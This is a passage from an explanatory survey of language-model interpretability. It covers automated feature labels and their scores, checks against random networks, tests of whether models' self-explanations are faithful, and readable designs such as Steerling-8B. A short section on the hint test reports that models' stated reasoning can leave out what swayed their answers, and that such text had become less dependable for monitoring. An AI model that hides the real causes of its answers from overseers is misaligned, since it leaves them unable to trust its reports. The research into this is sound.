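where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including $y$. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with "all" at 0.48, "the" at 0.36 and "your" at 0.16. Compared with "all", the three are 1, 0.75 and 0.33 times as likely. These ratios add up to 2.08, and 1 divided by 2.08 is 0.48. With a real vocabulary, most tokens contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the researchers estimated it from a sample of likely tokens chosen by a small version of GPT-2.

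In this game, 54 people made 1,640 comparisons. Their estimated perplexity was worse than that of the same small GPT-2 (117 million parameters). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means being as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. This result is less secure than the first because players could choose only 11 levels of confidence between 1% and 99%, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at judging probabilities.

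People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, including rare names and website clutter. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people studying a language model should expect it to have learned more about the text than they have.

### Choosing something people can predict

The players were predicting the text, whereas a simulatability test requires people to predict the model's output. A player who scored badly on the text could still guess the token GPT-3 ranked highest quite often, though nobody in the game tried to. But the results suggest that predicting a model token by token would be hard, because much of a model's advantage over people comes from a great many small facts about how often words occur together, and no explanation short enough to read could include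 them all. If people failed such a test, the explanation might be bad, or they might not know enough about web text.

Chance also limits the possible score. When a model gives "all" a probability of 0.48 and the program samples the next token, even someone who knew every probability would predict the token correctly only 48% of the time. An experimenter can avoid this by having people predict the model's most probable token instead, or by giving them only two tokens to choose between, as Yin and Neubig did when they tested contrastive explanations on students.

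For most purposes, it makes more sense to ask people to predict something coarser than the next token, such as whether the model will refuse. Suppose that after a dangerous request a model gives "I" a probability of 0.40, "Sorry" 0.35 and "Sure" 0.25, and that "I" and "Sorry" always begin refusals. A person who predicts "Sorry" is wrong about the most probable token but can still be right that the model will probably refuse, which is what a user or a safety tester wants to know. People could also be asked to predict the answer to a question, the topic of a reply or the choice of a tool.

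Coarse targets, such as whether an assistant will refuse a request, are easy to guess without understanding the model, so the controls matter even more. If an assistant refuses 5 requests in 100, someone who always predicts that it will answer will be right 95% of the time. A useful test would include equal numbers of refusals and answers, with many cases where the assistant behaves in ways people wouldn't expect, such as refusing a harmless request. It would also measure accuracy separately on those cases, because people need explanations most when the behavior is unexpected.

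However, asking people to predict a coarse target, such as whether a model will refuse, can't test a claim about a particular token. People might learn to predict refusals perfectly without finding out why a reply began with "Sorry" rather than "I". Predicting refusals also wouldn't help anyone check the account of how Claude compares the length of a word with the space left on a line. Testing these claims requires experiments inside the network, such as activation patching.

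## Explanations written by language models, and how they are scored

One published set of features for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 entries per layer. Naming them by hand would take far too long, so researchers have another language model do it. They also ask models to explain their own answers, which requires no access to the network's internals. Both methods produce fluent text, but a reader can't judge its accuracy by how sensible it sounds.

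### How a model labels a feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a program that labels features and checks the labels:

1. The program runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text and records how active the feature is at each token.
2. It picks 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active and marks the active tokens.
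3. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a label, such as "days of the week".
4. A judge, which is also a language model, sees the label and some new excerpts and predicts where the feature is active.
5. The program compares the judge's predictions with the recorded activity.

The choice of excerpts in the second step affects the label. Excerpts with the strongest activity produce precise labels that miss the weaker cases, while excerpts from the whole range can produce labels too vague to be useful. One label began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits something in almost any paragraph. It scored 0.68 on one test and 0.56 on another, where guessing would score about 0.5.

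OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then estimated each neuron's activity at every token from the label alone, which researchers call simulation. The score was the correlation between the simulated activity $s$ and the real activity $a$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

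Here $t$ runs over the tokens, and the bars mark averages. The table compares two possible labels for the same neuron, using invented numbers.

| | class | every | Wednesday | evening | . | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 |

Only about 1,700 of the 300,000 labels scored 0.8 or more.

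### Stricter tests of the best labels

Even those labels were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked, for 300 of them, whether the neuron was active on everything its label described and on nothing else. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

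On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero on a measure that combines the two figures, so this result is much better than chance, but it is still poor for labels that OpenAI's method had rated so highly.

The original score missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts for each neuron, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction $f$ of excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

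$$1 - (1 - f)^5 \approx 5f$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could guide changes to the model. After the prompt "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should write "2024". If a group of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the activity they had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model write "2001". The researchers ran experiments of this kind on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. For numbers, the neurons chosen by label did better than random ones but much worse than neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words, so the information was in the network but the labels did not locate it well.

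Some of the problems with these labels come from the vagueness of English. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language. A label written as code would be much easier to test, but fewer people could read it.

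### Cheaper scores

Researchers have since mostly moved from labelling neurons to labelling features. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored significantly higher than neurons. They also replaced simulation with simpler tests. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they mainly wanted to know whether its label separates text that activates it from text that doesn't.

In detection, the judge reads an excerpt and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

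People rated how well 81 labels fitted the text, on a scale from 1 to 4, so that the scores could be compared with human opinion. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each.

| Score | What the program tests | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Whether the judge can spot correctly marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Whether the judge can estimate activity at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
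| Detection | Whether the judge can spot excerpts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes those excerpts easier to predict | Not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Whether the label and those excerpts have similar vectors | $50 | 0.32 |

With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation could be luck. But fuzzing costs less than a fifth as much, so it would be the better choice even if the two were equally accurate.

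All five scores concern the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. One feature in Gemma-2-9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a sixth score. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, then measure whether a judge can guess the label more easily from the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a feature that seems meaningless from the text that activates it may still have a clear effect on the output.

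### Labelling a network that has learned nothing

Explanations of a model should score lower if the model hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, extracted features from the randomised network and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. In other versions, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, or used the network as it was before training.

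The fuzzing score is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between them was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers fed the trained network a new random vector for each token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

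The features suggest how a random network can score well. One was active on "papers", another on "Fest" and another on "small". A network with random parameters still performs the same calculation every time, so a given word keeps producing similar vectors. A feature can pick out that word, and the label then only has to name it.

Sometimes the labelling model produced a label that was more abstract than the excerpts supported. In the top excerpts for one feature of a random network, the active token was always "Stark", in the names of a university town, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. Llama's label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only that label might think the network had a concept of authority.

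Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features come to represent ideas that many words can express. It generally stayed lower in the random networks. Only the trained networks had many features that responded to a variety of tokens and still fitted their labels.

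The result shows that a high average score is weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts named in the labels, because a network that can't predict text at all can get a similar score. Heap and colleagues note that it doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless. The evidence for the conclusion about the "rabbit" features in Claude is stronger, because the researchers suppressed those features and the line of verse changed.

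### Partly random dictionaries

The auxiliary network that extracts the features, called a sparse autoencoder, needs a similar check. It approximates the model's internal vector $x$ as a weighted sum of stored directions $d_j$:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each direction is one feature, and $z_j$ is its activity. Training normally sets both the directions and the rule that determines when each feature is active.

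In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but prevented the autoencoder from learning properly. In one version, the directions stayed random. In a second, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the patterns that activate each feature stayed random. The table shows the results they highlight for Gemma-2-2B.

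| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the model's internal vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Using features to make targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some learning was still possible with partly random features. When the directions were fixed, the autoencoder could still learn when to activate each feature, which is what a label describes. When the directions could move a limited amount, up to 36% of a direction's squared length could be new. The small gaps therefore show that these tests barely distinguish trained features from random ones, but they don't prove that trained features are no better.

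In a simpler experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made their own data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the real features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore describe a model's activity fairly well using features that the model doesn't have.

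Some tests are better at distinguishing trained autoencoders from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that autoencoders with fixed random directions did markedly worse than fully trained ones when researchers used a few features to control how a model completes sentences like "John gave the drink to". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared several scores on an image model. Some fell sharply when the autoencoder was untrained or its activity was random, one hardly changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Researchers can run the same check on a new score before anyone relies on it.

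### Asking a model why it answered

Most users will never see a feature label. Instead, they ask the model for its reasons. The model writes these one token at a time, like any other text, with no guarantee that they match the calculation that produced the answer.

Researchers can test a self-explanation by checking whether it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, a property they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease and gives his age as the reason, a reader should expect a different answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment took a test like this and scored only two percentage points higher with GPT-4's explanations.

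Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger version with language models as the readers. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If a reader's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

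The result depends heavily on the choice of the second question. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation can't help a reader who doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using real records, such as those of patients, employees and bank customers, and pairing records that differed in at most two facts. They also used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In total, they used 7,000 pairs. Eighteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, explained their answers, and five models made the predictions.

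Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations.

The average combines very different results across subjects, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on.

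Misleading cases like this one, in which all five readers predicted wrongly, made up about 6% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. In the income-prediction task, changes to education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes to sex, race or age did not, so these cases don't look like systematic attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the main cause is that models are poor at describing how they use the most relevant facts.

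### Does a model know its own reasons?

An explanation might help a reader just by pointing out what matters in a case, no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain with each kind of explanation, and its last column divides the second figure by the first.

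| Models explained | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better than explanations from other models in every model family, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But about 90% of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model with no access to the workings of the model it was explaining.

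The last tenth also has a more ordinary explanation. A model that gives heavy weight to chest pain when it diagnoses one patient will probably do the same for the next, and will probably mention chest pain when asked for its reasons. Its explanation would then predict its answers better than another model's would, even if the model had no access to how it reached the first answer. Ruling this out would require comparing the explanation with activity inside the network.

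*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists models that interpret themselves as one of six directions for research on the insides of networks. In July 2026, Gurnee and others addressed part of this question by studying internal representations that a model can put into words. Any faithful self-explanation depends on such representations, because a model can't report a cause it can't express.

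### Planting a cause

In the hint test, the researcher knows one cause of the answer because they put it there. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is

$$\frac{\text{explanations that mention the hint}}{\text{answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

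If 50 answers out of 200 switch to the hinted option and the explanations for 15 of those 50 mention the hint, the score is 30%. The other 150 answers don't count, since the hint may have had no effect on them. Some answers would have switched by chance, so a careful experimenter runs each question several times with and without the hint.

Chen and others used this test in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A single failure is strong evidence against an explanation, because it left out something that demonstrably affected the answer. A success is weaker evidence in its favor, since an explanation that mentions the influence of a professor's opinion might still leave out something else.

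Mayne and colleagues object that the test works only on models that hints can mislead. As models improve, hints change fewer of their answers, and the score comes to depend on a handful of cases. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Their own test avoids this problem because even a perfect model should change its answer when the facts change.

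But the two tests measure different things. A model could describe its use of medical facts well enough to get a high normalised gain and never mention that it follows the professor. The hint test is better suited to finding concealed motives, although a planted remark is only a mild substitute for something a model has reason to hide. Mayne and colleagues leave open how a model's explanations compare when it has an incentive to mislead and when it does not. This matters in practice because developers read models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this text had become less dependable for monitoring in its GPT-6 Astra model.

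### Training explanations to match attributions

Attribution offers another check, because a researcher can score the words of the question twice, once for their influence on the answer and once for their influence on the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, call the match between the two self-consistency. They collected over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models, and compared the words' ranks:

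$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks. If a question has four words and the explanation swaps only the top two, the squared differences sum to 2 and the score is 0.8.

Real scores were much lower. On one set of common-sense questions, explanations from the larger model averaged 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The models wrote five explanations for each answer, and with LIME the best of the five averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Explanations for wrong answers were about as consistent as those for right answers, so a user couldn't use the score to spot mistakes.

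Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the best of the five explanations to the worst. Consistency improved, including on other sets of questions, and the answers did not become less accurate. But a model trained using one attribution method didn't improve when measured with the other. More faithful explanations should have scored better under both methods, so the models may have learned only to score well on the one used in training.

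The measure also does not depend on what an explanation claims. Suppose a model writes "I did not take the applicant's sex into account". If the word "woman" in the application strongly influenced both that sentence and the decision, the two sets of scores will match, and the explanation will count as consistent although it is false.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Nearly all the scores in this section come from a language model reading an explanation, and whether that is acceptable depends on who the explanation is for.

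If the explanations will be read by another program, such as a monitor that checks an assistant's reasoning for signs of trouble, the best judge is that program itself, because the judge doesn't need to stand in for a person. If a developer tests explanations on GPT-5 but deploys a smaller model to read them, the test doesn't measure how well the smaller model understands them.

A judge is also a reasonable substitute for human raters when there are many labels to sort and a recorded fact to check them against. In fuzzing, the program records which tokens activated the feature, so a label can't score well just by sounding clever. The correlation of 0.69 with human ratings suggests that the judge can find most of the bad labels. However, the human raters saw each label and some text together. The comparison didn't test whether they could use the label to predict activity in new text, which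 is what the judge had to do.

Judges are least reliable as evidence that explanations help users. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors so that no single model would decide the result, but all five were language models and may share background knowledge and habits. Their experiment is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do, but it doesn't show that a doctor or a loan officer could use that information.

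In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, but part of that difference may come from how the researchers scored answers. On one type of yes-or-no question, their weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations. It could score below chance because it first decided whether it had enough information to predict an answer. An explanation could therefore raise its accuracy just by leading it to guess more often.

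The score also depends on the judge's ability. The weaker judge gained more from explanations because the stronger one already predicted more answers without them. A company could make its explanations look more useful by choosing a weaker judge, so comparisons between explanation methods need to use the same judge.

Before replacing users with a judge, a researcher can give both the same few hundred cases, with and without explanations. If the judge and the users agree on which explanations help, the judge can evaluate the remaining thousands of cases, at least for that task and that kind of reader. If they disagree, as they did for GPT-4's explanations, only the users' results show whether the explanations help them.

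## Language models designed to be readable

Developers can also design a model to be readable, instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, she argued, people could use the explanation instead of the model. But an explanation might match only 90% of the time, and a judge wouldn't know whether it matched in the case at hand. Rudin wanted high-stakes decisions to rest on models whose own calculations a person can follow. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use.

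Rudin thought the usual objection to readable models, that they are less capable, was mostly untrue for records with meaningful columns, such as criminal histories. Text is harder, because a single token means little by itself. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that transparent models used to lack the expressive power for complex language tasks, but that newer designs can stay competitive. They call a design intrinsically interpretable only if the model produces its output through its readable parts, so that changing one directly changes the output. A sparse autoencoder that researchers train on a finished model doesn't qualify, because the model runs the same without it.

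### Predictions that lead back to stored text

The simplest readable language models predict the next token by counting what followed similar text. The pair table uses only the latest token, but a program can instead search a large body of text for the longest sequence that matches the end of the prompt, and count which tokens followed it. Liu and others built such a system, infini-gram, in 2024 with 5 trillion tokens of text. If "So long and thanks for" appeared 40 times and "all" followed in 38 of them, the program would give "all" a probability of 0.95, and a reader could check this by opening all 40 passages.

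Infini-gram's top choice matched the next token of human-written text about 47% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% in the guessing game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, but on different text, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Counting fails when the prompt is unusual. As D'Angelo and colleagues point out, exact matches of long sequences are too rare to support reliable predictions, and plain counting gives every unseen continuation a probability of zero. One such token in a test document would make the training loss infinite. The classical remedy is to add a small number $\alpha$ to every count:

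$$p(y \mid \text{context}) = \frac{C(\text{context}, y) + \alpha}{N + \alpha V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of matches and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 40 matches, 50,000 tokens and an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, "all" has a probability of 0.84 and each unseen token has a probability of about two in a million. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the additions total 500, far more than the 40 real matches, so the probability of "all" falls to 0.07. A person can still follow every step, but the method gives a sensible unseen word the same probability as a ridiculous one.

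The Generalized Induction-Head Model, which Eunji Kim and others proposed, also searches the prompt, much as an induction head does. It looks for earlier passages that match the latest words exactly, and for passages that a small neural network scores as similar. This search raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points over other readable predictors and narrowed the gap with large neural models. The neural network also made the model slightly less readable, because a user can see which passage was matched but not why the network scored it as similar.

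### A layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B keeps most of an ordinary transformer and makes only the last stage readable. All the results below come from Guide Labs, which created the model, its list of concepts and most of the measures, and offers the model to users through a product.

Just before the unembedding, the program splits the transformer's final vector into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of named concepts. Each has a fixed direction, learned in training, and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The second part is a similar sum over unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels, and there are three of these for every named one. The third is a remainder, which holds whatever the concepts miss. Because the unembedding only multiplies and adds, every logit splits in the same way:

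$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and direction of a named concept, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of an unnamed one, $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, and $W_y$ is the unembedding's list of numbers for token $y$. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

The table shows the split for two candidates after "So long and thanks for", with invented concepts and numbers.

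| Part | Logit of "all" | Logit of "your" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: comic science fiction | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Named: expressions of gratitude | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Unnamed concepts | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The last column gives the answer to the contrastive question, which no attribution method has to estimate. Gratitude adds a lot to "all" but slightly more to "your", so it doesn't explain the choice between them.

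Steerling-8B needs labelled text to learn what the named concepts mean. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model then named the remaining clusters. Merging near-duplicates left a library of over 33,000 concepts, 38% of them scientific. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to apply the labels to about 11 billion passages, including Steerling-8B's training text.

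A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. During training, the program therefore combines the activations $k_t$ at the masked tokens into one probability for the passage:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 0.93, so one strong activation is enough for a high value. The model has to learn on its own which tokens express the concept.

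These labels are often imprecise. When the labelling model labelled passages it hadn't seen, a language-model judge rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means "moderately present". Steerling-8B learned its concepts from these labels, so the concepts are unlikely to have more precise meanings.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the library on people in two stages. In the first, nine participants saw only a list of words for each of 100 concepts. The program chose words that were much more common in passages with that label than elsewhere:

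$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "orbit" is one word in 500 in passages about planetary motion and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 200. Participants made up a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52. Participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, rated 27% as borderline and dismissed 17% as noise.

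Participants agreed moderately in their ratings. Differences between concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation, and the rest came from disagreement or chance. Participants were unanimous on whether the words were coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

In the second stage, eight participants rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the participants didn't rate every plausible name highly. The library's advantage was larger where the words were clearer, as expected if the names described a real pattern.

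This is good evidence that many of the names fit their words, but the study covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand of those in the library. The words came from the labelled passages rather than from Steerling-8B, so the study tested the library, not how the model uses it, and no one was asked to predict what the model would write.

To test the model itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after the model was trained on instructions. They also report a loss of 0.002 for detecting concepts in new text, but this is little evidence of good detection because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023 if each passage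 had about eight labels, the number the labelling model assigned in Guide Labs' tests.

### How much goes through the unnamed parts?

The contributions sum exactly because the program calculates the remainder by subtracting the concepts from the transformer's final vector. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make the split exact but almost uninformative. To discourage this, they randomly blank out part of the remainder during training.

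They also tried a version with no remainder, in which every prediction had to go through the concepts, but it performed enough worse that they put the remainder back. This is direct evidence for the usual reply to Rudin, since the part that no person can read improved performance.

To measure how much of a logit the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues use the share

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

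where each term is that part's total contribution. The average was 0.876 before the training on instructions and 0.893 after it, which leaves 11% to 12% for the remainder. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the invented example, the named concepts contribute 3.7 to "all" and the unnamed ones 3.0, for a share of 0.93. If the named ones contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 6.6, the share would be the same, and a person could read almost none of the prediction.

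Ignoring the signs of contributions when calculating the concepts' share of a logit can understate the remainder's effect. Suppose the named concepts add 5, the unnamed concepts subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' share is 9 out of 10, or 0.9, although the remainder is half of the final logit of 2.

Named and unnamed concepts also have to be kept separate, or information that belongs to a named concept could appear under an unnamed one. Training penalises overlap between the two. The overlap score, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after the training on instructions. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in a conversation, where a question and its answer can differ more than neighbouring passages of a document do.

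Even if the remainder were small, people couldn't see how the model arrived at its concepts, because ordinary attention heads and feed-forward networks compute the concept activations. A doctor might learn that "drug allergies" raised the logit of "penicillin" without learning whether that concept came from the meaning of the patient's sentence or from a single word in it. Steerling-8B can also score the words of the prompt, using the mask symbol as a baseline, which would help the doctor find the sentence but wouldn't show the steps between the sentence and the concept.

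Arithmetic shows how much can depend on those steps. A named concept has a fixed direction and its activation is never negative, so it always pushes the gap between two tokens the same way. A concept called "multiplication" therefore can't raise "12" relative to "14" after "3 × 4 =" and do the opposite after "2 × 7 =". That difference must come from other concepts or the remainder, and most of the calculation has already happened by then. An exact list of contributions could rank "multiplication" first without showing how the model got the right answer.

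A better test of the named directions is whether adding them changes what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors and had a language model judge whether the text then expressed that concept. After the first phase of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly their directions were added. The researchers thought this happened because the model had not been exposed to such changes, so they trained it to respond to them. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the average for fluency rose from 0.97 to 1.06. When the concept was described in the prompt instead, the earlier version averaged 0.91 for expressing it and 1.59 for fluency. Adding the directions therefore influences what the model writes, but makes the writing less fluent.

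### The cost in capability

To find out whether the concept layer becomes more of a burden as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without it. They did this for autoregressive and diffusion models, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing budgets. The best loss at each budget $C$ followed a curve of the form

$$L = a\,C^{b}$$

where a more negative $b$ means faster improvement. Adding the concept layer changed $b$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for the autoregressive models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models.

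Readable models seem to improve rapidly as they grow because the smallest ones start with a severe handicap that disappears with scale. The concept library stays the same size while the transformer grows, so the concept layer holds about 89% of the parameters in a model built on a 10-million-parameter transformer but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As Madsen and colleagues point out, this improvement doesn't mean that readable models will overtake the others. But their results also show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. A curve that allows for a minimum possible loss, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

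The measures of readability also generally improved with scale, though Steerling-8B fell a little short of the trend on two of the four. Extrapolating from the small models gave a concept share of 0.915 and a name match of 3.87, but Steerling-8B scored 0.876 and 3.77 before instruction training.

Madsen and colleagues then compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Each of the two columns shows averages over a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

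| Model | Before training on instructions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the base model comes within about 10% of its peers, and on these figures it is 11% below their average. The gap is 26% for the instruction-trained version, which is the one users would talk to. Readability may not be the main cause, because the other models were trained with more computation and Steerling-8B's first training phase included too little mathematics and code. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the comparison can't show how much performance a leading model would lose if it were made readable.

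### Units that work like yes-or-no questions

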